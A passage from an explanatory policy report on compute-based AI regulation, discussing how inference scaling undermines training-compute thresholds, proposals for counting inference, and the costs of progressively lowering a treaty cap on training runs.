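Even a threshold that is lowered as fast as training efficiency improves can miss gains from running a model for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern inference, found that no existing threshold law imposes a duty based on inference compute. In the paper's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at length or makes many attempts. That hundredfold reduction equals more than four years of efficiency gains at threefold a year.

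Some models have closed gaps like this in practice. In *Position*, a paper on gains that rules about models can miss, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite a technique that let a 4-billion-parameter model perform about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by combining and improving its own attempts. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

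This substitution has limits. As Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. But developers are quickly increasing the amount of inference compute that models can use well.

Ord suggests that the law cover any model pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model above a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, if its developer trained it to benefit from long inference. Developers now train most leading models that way, so the lower threshold would in effect become the main one. It would cover far more models, but regulators could still apply it before anyone used them.

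*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the two kinds of compute on a logarithmic scale:

**score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)**

The weights *a* and *b* reflect how much training and inference each contribute to capability. If *b* is half of *a*, 100 times as much inference counts the same as 10 times as much training. The right weights probably differ between tasks, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that researchers understand the returns to training much better than the returns to inference.

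Regulators would also have to decide which inference to count. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 300 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens. About 17 million questions that each required this much computation would match the 10²⁵ FLOP of the training run. A popular chatbot would therefore reach a limit on total inference long before one person using a model to plan an attack would. A limit per question could target difficult tasks more easily, but users could split a task into several questions or save partial results for another system to continue, as *AI Agents Should be Regulated* warns.

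Cloud companies could do some of the counting. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests adding up all the compute used to develop and deploy a model, with cloud companies watching for unusually heavy inference. The paper acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because the companies would have to learn something about what their customers are doing. This monitoring would also miss people who run downloaded models on their own chips.

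Goemans and colleagues propose keeping rules for individual models and adding rules for the companies that develop them and the cloud services that run them. A cap on an actor's chips or total operations already limits inference, so the failure to cover inference is mainly a problem for thresholds on single training runs.

### How far a cap can fall

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and lowers the limit exactly as fast as efficiency rises. The table shows when the limit would reach various levels. The two single-chip rows assume that the chip runs for a year at 40 percent utilisation, and the gaming card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second.

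| The limit falls to | What takes about that much compute | 2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | A language model with about a billion parameters | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | One H100 running for a year | 6.3 years | 4.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | One gaming card running for a year | 9.6 years | 6.1 years | 3.7 years |
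| 10²⁰ FLOP | AlphaFold, the protein model | 13 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

The figure for a billion parameters comes from the Commission's guidelines. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's experts checked it against eight models that had 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A university department can afford to train models of that size, so the ban would cover ordinary academic research within a few years.

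The number of projects to monitor rises as the limit falls. Kumar and Manning counted 4 notable models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2023, 19 above 10²⁴ and 54 above 10²³. The true increase is steeper, because their database leaves out many small models that few people cite or use. Specialised tools also add to the total. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that biological models generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose ones, so many more laboratories could train them.

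Inspection methods also work less well at small scales. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, it would misclassify 50,000 of a million computing jobs. Researchers developed it for cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. It also becomes less accurate when developers spread training across several providers. A gaming card in someone's home may have no provider to report it. To enforce the limit there, governments would have to put meters in consumer chips or search private property, and most of the people affected would be playing games or doing harmless research.

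Governments would probably stop lowering the limit before then. Exempting narrow tools such as AlphaFold would spare some research, but inspectors would have to examine what each small project was training. Governments could also wait to lower the limit until they needed to. If efficiency triples each year, a single cut from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years would extend the ban on a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today to 8.4 years. But unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s could start training it after 5.7 years, so the last 2.7 years of the ban would depend on inspectors finding much smaller clusters.
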